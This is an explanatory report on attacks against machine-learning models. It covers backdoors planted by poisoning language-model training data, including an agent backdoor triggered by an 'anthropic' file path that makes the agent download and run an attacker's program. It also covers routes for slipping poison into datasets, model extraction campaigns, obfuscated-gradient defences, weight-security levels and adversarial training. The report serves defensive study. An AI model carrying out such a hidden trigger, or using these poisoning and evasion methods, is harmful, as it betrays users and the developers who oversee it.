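A backdoor can also leave a language model's scores on standard tests almost unchanged. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. Its scores on eight standard tests all stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

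In another experiment by Souly and colleagues, the poisoned model scored higher than the clean one. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, giving the finished model further training, once with poisoned data and once without. On a set of easy science questions, the original model scored 95%, the model fine-tuned without poison 50%, and the poisoned model 75%. A buyer choosing between the two fine-tuned models by score would therefore have chosen the one with the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suggest that the poisoned model did better because its training data was more varied.

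### A nearly constant number of documents

Earlier research on poisoning language models assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For large models, that share is an enormous amount of text, which suggested that they would be harder to poison. Souly and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on that share.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data per weight, a common rule for making good use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and data. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, inserted at random points in training, and ran each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

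The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a short trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of real text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a trained model, Souly and colleagues gave it 300 passages with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of its continuations, which is higher for less predictable text. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, since the text is then noticeably garbled.

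The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The backdoor appeared at about the same stage of training in small and large models, after training on a similar number of poisoned documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens, of which the poison made up about 0.00016%. The table compares these 250 documents with the number of documents of the same length that an attacker would need for a 0.1% share, given the standard amount of training text for each model size.

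| Model size (weights) | Training text (tokens) | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

The likely reason is that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so it doesn't weaken the model's learned response to that phrase. Larger models also learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned text. Consistent with this, each poisoned document was less effective when many were packed into the same step.

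Fine-tuning followed the same rule. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse them otherwise. They then fitted a formula to the success rate for β poisoned examples in a dataset of n:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β).

By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. They caution that other formulas would fit nearly as well, so only the weak dependence on n deserves much trust. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch from English to German, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80%, again in datasets of 1,000 to 100,000. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of backdoors planted through fine-tuning, also treats the small absolute number of poisoned examples as a pattern that holds across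 settings.

### How far the result extends

Producing gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor can do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the experiment makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. The largest model tested was also far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

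Backdoors can also fade with further training on clean data. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the backdoor's success rate slowly fell when they continued training on clean text. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, for reasons they could not explain. A large amount of clean fine-tuning almost completely removed the Llama backdoor. Training GPT-3.5-turbo on 50 to 100 examples of answering German questions in English greatly weakened its language switch. Souly and colleagues did not run these tests on the gibberish backdoor.

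This left open whether poison in pretraining, the first stage of training, survives the later stages that turn a model into a useful assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that it can. The researchers trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

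Hu and colleagues used two triggers. One was a string of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was a file path containing the name "anthropic". Anthropic staff might type such a path during normal work, so the attacker wouldn't need to do anything after the poisoning. The table gives the share of test requests for which the agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

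| Model size (weights) | File path as trigger | Unusual characters as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works makes it look more reliable than it is in a single attempt. A 92.7% success rate by this measure is compatible with an average success rate as low as 8% per attempt. Even that lower rate is dangerous for an agent that many people use every day, because the attacker needs only one success.

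The poison worked best when it stated the false rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software change. Poison that imitated a conversation between a user and an agent was usually less effective. Hu and colleagues explain that clean training teaches an agent how to use its tools without correcting what it has already learned about when to use them. General tests again failed to reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on these tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

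These results don't settle whether a complex backdoor also needs only a constant number of documents. A 0.1% share of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much poison as in the gibberish experiment. All three models were also trained on the same amount of text, so the number of poisoned documents never varied separately from their share. Success remained above zero for the largest model when Hu and colleagues cut the share to 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used. The rise in success with model size is the more worrying finding, though a trend across three small models may not hold for frontier models.

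### How an outsider gets data into a training set

In both studies, the researchers added the poisoned data directly to the training set. A real attacker first has to get it there, most easily by publishing it somewhere developers are likely to copy data from.

Wikipedia is an obvious target because anyone can edit it and most developers of language models use it. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but developers train on a copy made at a particular moment, so a malicious edit only has to be live when the copy is made. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. This would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used collection of training text. That share is nearly three times what Hu and colleagues used, and about 1,700 times the share that 250 documents made up in the 13-billion-parameter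 model's training data.

Some image datasets have a different weakness because they are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. If the owner of an address lets it expire, an attacker can buy it and replace the image. A developer who checked the dataset last year but downloads it again now may train on images that nobody has checked.

Systems that learn from their users are even more exposed. Cinà and colleagues mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that was meant to learn language from conversations but learned to make offensive statements. They also describe extremists who uploaded mislabelled pictures to manipulate Google's image search.

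Fine-tuning data is harder for an outsider to reach, because developers usually commission or select it themselves. But the datasets are smaller and outside contractors often write them, so one dishonest contractor could supply the few dozen poisoned examples the experiments needed. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have done less work on how practical this attack is.

### Accidental errors

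Large datasets contain many accidental errors, such as mislabeled signs and garbled text from web pages. These errors usually do much less harm than the same number of deliberate ones.

In the red-only classifier example, suppose the staff accidentally swap the labels of ten typical stop signs and ten typical speed limit signs. The average red value for "stop" falls from 0.60 to 0.56, and the average for "speed limit" rises from 0.20 to 0.24. The halfway point is still 0.40, so the twenty wrong labels don't move the threshold. The attacker moved it with only ten pictures because they were extreme and all shifted the threshold in the same direction.

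Cinà and colleagues cite research showing that even an attacker who can only change labels can do far more damage by choosing the best ones to change than by changing labels at random. Finding the best set is very hard, because there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to pick ten pictures out of 200, but attackers can use approximate methods.

For language models, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how corrupted text affects general quality. They trained models with different shares ε of corrupted text and compared their perplexity on clean text with that of models trained without it. The relative increase roughly followed a power law,

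Δ ≈ C εᵃ,

where C and a depend on the model's size and the length of training. The simplest theory predicts a = 2. A well-trained model sits at the bottom of a smooth valley in the loss, and a small share of bad text shifts it sideways by a distance proportional to ε. Since the floor of the valley is nearly flat, the loss rises only with the square of that distance. A tenth of the corruption would then do a hundredth of the damage.

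The measured exponents were not whole numbers, so real training tolerates corruption less well than this in some respects. Halder and colleagues attribute the difference to rare examples that carry a lot of information. In a simplified model with many such examples, the exponent a can fall below 1, so cutting the corruption to a tenth leaves more than a tenth of the damage.

Whatever the exponent, a general loss of quality depends on the share of bad text and shrinks as clean text is added. The gibberish backdoor depended on the number of poisoned documents, and adding clean text made little difference. Halder and colleagues used larger shares than the backdoor studies because they were looking for this general loss. But they too planted the corruption themselves, and none of these experiments measures how many honest mistakes would do as much harm as 250 chosen documents.

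Accidental flaws in training data can be as harmful as deliberate poisoning if they consistently appear with one label. Suppose one contractor photographs nearly all the signs for a 50 limit with a camera that has a speck of dust on its lens. The classifier may learn to associate the speck with "speed limit 50" and then misread a stop sign seen through any lens with a similar speck. The model learns this accidental association in the same way as a backdoor planted by an attacker.

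### Finding the poison

Manufacturers already look for labelling mistakes, for example by having two people label each picture. This catches a contractor who labels stop signs as speed limit signs, but it misses clean-label poison, since those pictures are labelled correctly and both people will agree on the label.

Cinà and colleagues sort defences into six families. Before or during training, a defender can remove suspicious examples or use a training method that limits the influence of any one of them. After training, the defender can inspect the model for signs of a backdoor, try to reconstruct the trigger, or remove the backdoor by retraining or pruning the model. While the model is in use, the defender can screen inputs for triggers.

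Which defences are possible depends on what the defender can access. A manufacturer that buys a finished classifier can't clean training data it has never seen. According to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), defences applied during or after training need white-box access, and those applied after training also need a small set of clean data. A customer who can only send queries to a model can't examine its weights or training data.

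Filtering text is difficult at the scale of pretraining. The 260 billion tokens in the largest experiment would fill about 155 million documents of 1,680 tokens each. A filter that wrongly rejects 1% of clean documents would throw away about 1.5 million of them to find 250 poisoned ones. If it caught 90% of the poisoned documents, an attacker could publish 2,500 instead of 250 and expect about 250 to get through. Gibberish after a strange phrase is easy to recognise, but the prose that Hu and colleagues used looks like ordinary technical writing and has no fixed format for a filter to search for.

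The defender does have an advantage because, as Souly and colleagues point out, the attacker must choose the poison before training, while the defender can inspect both the data and the trained model afterwards. Checks on the model are promising, since the agent that Dabholkar and colleagues gave read-only access to the weights flagged every backdoored model. But those backdoors were made by editing the weights directly, and backdoors learned from data may leave different traces.

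## Can keeping a model secret protect it?

Keeping a model secret makes its errors harder for an attacker to find but doesn't correct them. The controls that stop people from reading the weights can also stop people from changing them. How much secrecy helps depends on how long it lasts and on whether the attacker needs to know the secret at all.

### The case for secrecy

Keeping a model's weights secret makes it harder to attack. In experiments by Awad and colleagues, attacks built on surrogate models needed roughly three to sixteen times the budget to do as much damage as attacks that used the target's own weights.

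If a surrogate is not good enough, the attacker has to query the real model. A manufacturer that runs the classifier as an online service can limit each customer's queries, log them and close suspicious accounts. To find one adversarial example, an attacker typically sends hundreds of nearly identical pictures of the same sign, which few honest customers would do.

Secrecy also gives the operator time to respond to attacks. If somebody finds a sticker that fools the service, the operator can retrain the model or add a check, and every customer gets the corrected version at once. The attacker then has to search again without knowing what has changed. If the weights were public, the attacker could prepare a hundred stickers in private before the operator noticed anything.

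Reading a model's weights and changing them are separate abilities, but much the same measures guard against both. A manufacturer can make the weights file harder to steal or replace by limiting access to a few people, requiring two of them to approve any access, and logging what they do.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The best-known argument against relying on secrecy dates from 1883, when the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers in *La Cryptographie militaire*. One rule was that a cipher must not depend on the secrecy of its design, so that it could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key, a short piece of information chosen by the sender and receiver, has to stay secret. Another rule was that they must be able to change the key whenever they like. Kerckhoffs's principle, as cryptographers now call it, is that a system should stay secure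 even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key.

The reasons were practical. Many people build, use and repair a cipher machine, and the enemy will probably capture one eventually. The army would then have to replace every machine if it had relied on a secret design, but it could change a key the same evening.

For the road-sign classifier, the principle means assuming that the attacker knows the architecture, the training method and any defence the manufacturer has added. The weights are the obvious candidate for the key, since nobody can compute the model's gradient without them, but they differ from a key in several important ways.

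Weights are expensive to replace. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A sign classifier costs far less to train, but the manufacturer would have to test the new version before putting it in cars.

A manufacturer that retrains its classifier after a theft may not gain much protection either. A new key is unrelated to the old one, but two models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. For example, the attacks that Miller and Vosoughi built on one network also fooled a separately trained network of the same design.

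An attacker also doesn't need an exact copy of the model, whereas the key to a good cipher is useless if it is wrong in one place. An attack computed on a surrogate can have most of the effect of a white-box attack even if the surrogate's gradient only roughly matches the target's.

### Reading the weights from the answers

Every answer a model gives reveals something about its weights, whereas a good cipher doesn't reveal its key however many encrypted messages the enemy collects. For example, the two-number classifier from the section on weights computes z = 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1 from the amounts of red and white, and gives "stop" a score of s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). An attacker who knows this formula but not the numbers 4, −2 and −1 can recover z from any score, because z = ln(s/(1 − s)). Three queries are enough to find the three numbers, even if the service rounds its scores to two decimal places.

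| Query (x₁, x₂) | Score returned | Calculated z | True z |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.27 | −0.99 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.95 | 2.94 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 0.05 | −2.94 | −3 |

The top row gives the constant, −0.99. Subtracting it from the other two values gives 3.94 for the weight on red and −1.95 for the weight on white.

If the service returns only labels, the attacker can find the decision boundary by repeatedly halving an interval, as in the label-only attack described earlier. With no white in the picture, the label changes at x₁ = 0.25. With x₂ = 0.50, it changes at x₁ = 0.50. The straight line through these two points is the whole boundary, which is all an evasion attack needs. Withholding the scores raises the number of queries required from three to about twenty.

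Solving for the exact weights is much harder when a network has millions of them, but the attacker doesn't need exact weights. They can send the service their own photographs, record the answers and train a surrogate on the photographs and answers together. This is called distillation when the aim is to transfer one model's abilities to another, and developers often do it legitimately with their own models. Vassilev and colleagues use "model extraction" for any attack meant to obtain information about a model, such as its architecture or weights. RAND lists extraction and distillation separately among the ways to steal a model. Most of the experts it consulted agreed that it was very uncertain how feasible such AI-specific attacks were.

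### Access control, withheld information and hidden gradients

People use "secrecy" for three practices that protect different things.

| Practice | Example for the road-sign classifier | How an attacker gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Only a few people and programs can read or change the weights and training data | Steals a copy, bribes an employee or takes the file from a car |
| Withholding information | The service returns only a label, and the manufacturer doesn't publish the architecture | Sends more queries, or builds a surrogate |
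| Hiding gradients | An extra processing step makes the model's gradient useless | Uses an approximate gradient |

Ordinary access control protects a weights file as well as it protects other valuable files. It is limited mostly by how many people need the file and where copies have to go.

The architecture is much harder to keep secret than the weights. RAND notes that an engineer can memorize it, many employees need to know it, and an attacker might infer it from stolen weights. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers the wider know-how behind AI systems, some of which can leak through a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Its main recommendation is to divide the knowledge so that few people hold all of it, which at the highest levels means restricting remote work and travel.

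Training data is often hard to keep secret too, because developers collect much of it from public sources or buy it from companies that also sell to others.

Outputs that a developer withholds can still leak through flaws in the surrounding software. Many developers do not show customers the full reasoning trace that a language model writes before it answers, partly because competitors could train on it. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, describes a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long conversations. The flaw let researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could make it cheaper to distil a rival model.

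A defence that hides gradients doesn't keep the model secret. The attacker may have every file, and the defence relies on the usual attack procedure failing when the attacker runs it.

### Obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine original papers reported robustness against an attacker who has the model's weights. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning their design left the attacker without a useful gradient to follow. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, within the limits each original paper had set for the attacker.

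Suppose the manufacturer adds a step to the two-number classifier that rounds each number to one decimal place. A tiny change to the amount of red now usually has no effect on the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't change the picture. But the errors remain, and the attacker can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient and take the same steps as before, from the clean stop sign at (0.60, 0.50) to (0.52, 0.58). The defence rounds this to (0.5, 0.6), where z = −0.2 and the classifier outputs "speed limit". Without the rounding, z was −0.08, so the defence moved the picture further past the boundary.

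Athalye and colleagues call a missing or incorrect gradient of this kind "shattered". Their general method is to run the model unchanged, but replace the step that causes the problem with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. One of the defences they broke this way turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. For example, 0.66 became 1111110000.

Other defences made the gradient random. One resized each picture by a random amount and put a random border around it, so a gradient calculated for one version was of little use for the next. Its designers dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random versions, as attackers do for printed objects, and reduced the model's accuracy to zero.

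Defences in a third group repeatedly processed the picture before classifying it. The gradient had to pass back through so many steps that it shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control. An attacker can overcome this too, by approximating the gradient or reformulating the problem to avoid the long calculation.

The table compares the designers' reported accuracy under attack with the accuracy under the new attacks. The rows use different datasets and budgets, so they are not comparable with each other.

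| Defence | Reported by its designers | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values as ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Picture rebuilt from clean fragments and similar changes | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and borders | 32.8% | 0% |
| Picture "purified" by a generative model | 46% | 9% |

Adversarial training alone gave about 50% accuracy under the conditions of the second row. Adding the obfuscation therefore made the model weaker, because the model trained against a poor attack and learned to resist only that attack. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below what its paper claimed.

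A tester can often recognise hidden gradients from inconsistent results. An attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can, so an attack without the weights should never work better. Yet an attack transferred from another model cut the accuracy of the adversarially trained classifier in the second row to 67%, while the designers' own attack with the weights had left it at 80%. Gradients may also be hidden if random guessing finds errors that a gradient-based attack misses, or if an attack with an unlimited budget fails on some pictures.

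Athalye and colleagues also argue that in a convincing threat model, the attacker should at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to send queries. The defender may reasonably keep the weights, the training data and the random numbers drawn while the model runs secret. This is close to Kerckhoffs's principle, with the weights as the key. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, since a defence that only slows an attack from one second to ten does not make the model more robust.

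They accept that one defence, which rebuilds pictures from clean fragments, may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it rebuilds them. That benefit is real, but it depends on keeping the design secret, and the manufacturer can't easily change the design once it leaks. Vassilev and colleagues give the main reason for still testing against an attacker with full knowledge, which is that it shows how a system performs in the worst case.

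### Extraction by queries

The largest known extraction campaigns involve language models. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns …*. They accuse six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies say the models included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to TechRadar, the Chinese embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations of this kind.

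The operators planned for limits and monitoring. They spread requests over the developers' own services, cloud providers, resellers that obscure who the customer is, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". If one route was blocked, the system automatically switched to another. The operators also checked the quality of the answers to detect countermeasures.

Earlier disclosures show that limits on individual accounts are not enough to protect a model. Just Security reports that Anthropic found three Chinese laboratories had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which many honest customers would exceed.

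The agencies therefore recommend looking for patterns across accounts and companies. Warning signs include new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and subscriptions that are used far more than one person could manage. The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers to suspected extraction attempts, so that the copied data is less useful. This would be risky for a road-sign service, because an honest customer who was wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI, describes the same trade-off in monitoring for misuse. A stricter monitor catches more attackers but also flags more harmless requests.

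These campaigns aimed to build competing products, not to find adversarial examples, but they show that determined customers can collect enough answers to train a copy of a model, which can then serve as a surrogate. An evasion attack needs far fewer queries than copying a model. If it takes 1,000 queries and the service allows 500 per account, the attacker needs two accounts. Query limits are more useful against someone who wants to copy the entire model or has to repeat the search for thousands of pictures.

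Even a perfect monitor could not detect an attack while it was being prepared entirely on a surrogate model. Shah and colleagues cite a method that searches for a string of text that makes a language model comply with harmful requests. Researchers ran the search only on open models, but the strings it found also worked on closed ones.

### Theft and security levels

RAND lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from unpatched software and bribery to a military takeover of the building. It found evidence that attackers have used the vast majority of them. By the time RAND published the list, at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked. RAND cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

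The theft of a model can go unnoticed because the thief only takes a copy. In SecurityWeek's example, criminals who stole the weights of a bank's fraud detector would learn how it recognises fraud and how they might avoid detection. The bank would have no reason to replace the model if it believed the model was still secret.

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

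| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Restricted and logged access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights stored only on servers, not on personal devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; query monitoring and limits per account |
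| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the lower two levels but not about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The experts also disagreed about whether limits on output speed work without interfering with legitimate use.

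Such limits rely on the size of large models. If a data centre limited outgoing data to one megabit per second, copying a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days, which leaves time to notice. At the same rate, copying a sign classifier with 25 million weights, stored in two bytes each, would take less than seven minutes. RAND's proposals assume very large models, and these limits would do little to protect a small one.

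In practice, security was still well below the higher levels. *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, which doesn't meet even SL2. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national programme to reach it.

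*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of detailed requirements, published in March 2026 and intended to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. The requirements are designed against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The model's weights would be kept in "enclaves" inside a network with no outside connection. Only signed and tested code could run there, and a physical limit on outgoing data would prevent theft even if everything else failed.

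Google DeepMind has adopted part of RAND's scheme. In February 2025, it began to recommend security levels for models that reach particular dangerous capabilities (Google DeepMind, 2025), and in April 2026 it updated the policy with version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, the standard for misuse risks is now "Security Level 2+". This adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, largely the attackers RAND assigns to SL3. One method, Shah and colleagues explain, is to let staff do their ordinary work through a controlled interface, so that fewer of them need direct access to the weights.

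### Models in cars and public base models

None of these measures can keep the weights in a data centre if the product has to run the model itself. A car has to read signs without waiting for a network connection, so every car carries a copy of the classifier. The manufacturer can encrypt the weights, but the car must contain whatever is needed to decrypt them. Someone who buys one car can spend months trying to extract the weights from its computer. If they succeed, they have the weights for every car that runs the same version.

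Special chips can make the weights harder to extract by decrypting them only inside the processor. But Thiergart and colleagues note that even manufacturers of data-centre processors exclude physical attacks from their threat models. A car's owner has unlimited physical access, so the carmaker should expect the weights to leak eventually. Query limits don't help either, because the owner can show printed signs to the car's camera without opening an account.

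Many manufacturers retrain a public image model on road signs because this is cheaper than training one from scratch. An attacker can download the same public model. If the manufacturer retrained only the last layer, the attacker already knows how the classifier computes its features, and keeping the new weights secret protects only that layer.

### When the developer publishes the weights

Some developers release their models' weights so that anyone can study, run and adapt them. RAND points out that securing particular copies then no longer has any value. The developer also can't take the release back. It can publish a corrected version, but people can keep using the old one. Because they can run the model themselves, they don't have to send queries that the developer could monitor.

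For language models, the main consequence of releasing the weights is that anyone can remove the safeguards by further training, which Shah and colleagues describe as easy. They also discuss "unlearning", an attempt to remove a dangerous ability from a model altogether. Researchers dispute whether current methods remove the knowledge or only suppress it. Suppression can be useful in a closed model, where users can't retrain the weights to bring the ability back, but it gives much less protection in an open one.

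A public release also gives attackers a better surrogate for models that remain secret. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced open-weight models, which researchers say is closing its gap in AI capability with the United States. Attackers have less reason to steal a secret model as public models approach its abilities.

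Publishing a model also helps defenders. A manufacturer can test an open model with the strongest known attacks before using it, and can search the weights for backdoors, as the agent in Dabholkar and colleagues' experiment did. With a closed model, the manufacturer has to rely on the supplier's tests.

### What secrecy does against each kind of attack

Keeping a model secret delays evasion attacks and makes them harder. It works best for an online service whose operator monitors the queries, and worst for a classifier in a product that anyone can buy. In both cases the model's errors remain, so the protection can disappear in a day if the weights leak. Shah and colleagues observe that, after more than 9,000 papers on adversarial robustness, an attacker who has an image classifier's weights can still easily find adversarial examples for it.

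Secrecy does little against poisoning. The contributor who uploads doctored photographs doesn't need to see the rest of the training data, and the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments worked without being tailored to the text around them. Hiding which websites the manufacturer collects pictures from would make the attacker's job harder, but popular sources are easy to guess. Under the draft SL5 standard, the weights sit in an isolated enclave, but training data still has to come in from outside. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available methods for detecting poisoned data are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They require automated screening and human review, and hope that research will produce something better.

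Access control is a strong defence against tampering with a model's weights, but restricting who can change the weights matters more than restricting who can read them. A manufacturer that uses a public model can still prevent others from changing its copy and check that the file matches the one the developer published. Keeping the weights secret also doesn't stop an attacker from flipping bits in the memory where they are stored.

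Keeping a model secret doesn't protect it from natural perturbations. A classifier that misreads a sign partly covered by snow will do so whether its weights are secret or public. Hiding the gradient doesn't help either, as Ford and colleagues found when they tested defences that do this against Gaussian noise.

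## What do robustness methods achieve, and what do they cost?

Robustness methods are meant to remove a model's errors under a chosen kind of change to the input, so that the model stays accurate even if the attacker has the weights. Keeping the model secret leaves those errors in place. The most successful method, adversarial training, raises accuracy under attack from 0% to about 74% on a standard set of small pictures. However, it takes a lot of computing, lowers accuracy on clean pictures and gives no guarantee against untried attacks. Randomised smoothing and formal verification provide proofs of robustness, but only for very small changes or fairly small networks. Training on damaged pictures works well against natural perturbations but much less well against an attacker.

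### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small after an attacker has done as much damage as possible to each picture:

minimise over w: (1/n) Σ max ℓ(yᵢ, xᵢ + δᵢ, w), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every picture.

This is called a min-max problem. The attacker chooses each change δᵢ to maximize the loss within the budget, and the trainer chooses the weights to minimize the resulting average loss. Nobody can find the worst δᵢ exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD).

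Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, follow the usual recipe for CIFAR-10, the set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. One training round works like this:

1. The program takes a batch of one or two thousand training pictures and adds a small random change to each.
2. It runs ten steps of PGD against the current weights. Each step moves every pixel value by 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, within a budget of 8.
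3. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the attacked pictures, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

The trainer has to generate new attacks for the next round because the weights have changed. Bartoldson and colleagues also include the clean pictures in the loss, so the trainer can choose how to balance accuracy on them against accuracy under attack.

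The two-number classifier from the earlier sections computes z = 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 1 and outputs "stop" if z is above zero. With a budget of ε = 0.08, PGD moved a clean stop sign from (0.60, 0.50) to (0.52, 0.58), where z = −0.08 and the output is wrong. One training step on this attacked picture, with a step size of 0.1, changes the weights to about 4.03 and −1.97 and the constant to about −0.95. The attacked picture now has z = 0.004, just enough for "stop". Because the classifier is linear, no other change within the budget would lower z further, so this sign is now safe at ε = 0.08.

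But the same step raises z for every speed limit sign, which moves those signs closer to being misread. Later rounds of training will include attacked speed limit signs, which will push the boundary back. If a stop sign and a speed limit sign are so similar that the attacker can turn both into the same picture, no weights can classify both correctly under attack, and training can only trade errors on one for errors on the other.

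### The best scores so far

Researchers compare robust image models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Its standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are improved versions of PGD, one searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary, and one uses the model's scores but not its gradients.

The table shows leading results. The budget is the largest change allowed to any one pixel value on the 0-to-255 scale. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ImageNet figures come from *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), which retested a leading model on 5,000 photographs.

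| Pictures | Budget (ε) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 78.5% | 58.3% |

On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, an ordinarily trained network gets 94.8% of clean pictures right and 0% under attack. Adversarial training clearly works: the best-known early model, from 2018, scores 44.0% under attack, and a model from October 2020 scores 65.9%. Progress has slowed, though. The model that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 was still in first place in April 2026.

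That model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. With ten PGD steps, each training round takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Robust models also need far more data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so Bartoldson and colleagues used an image generator to make 300 million more and trained on one real picture for every seven synthetic ones.

They also estimated how much further this approach can go. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted the loss L with a formula that, for perfect synthetic pictures, becomes

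L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E.

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures, so the first two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large they get. The fit implies that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record model used. That would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

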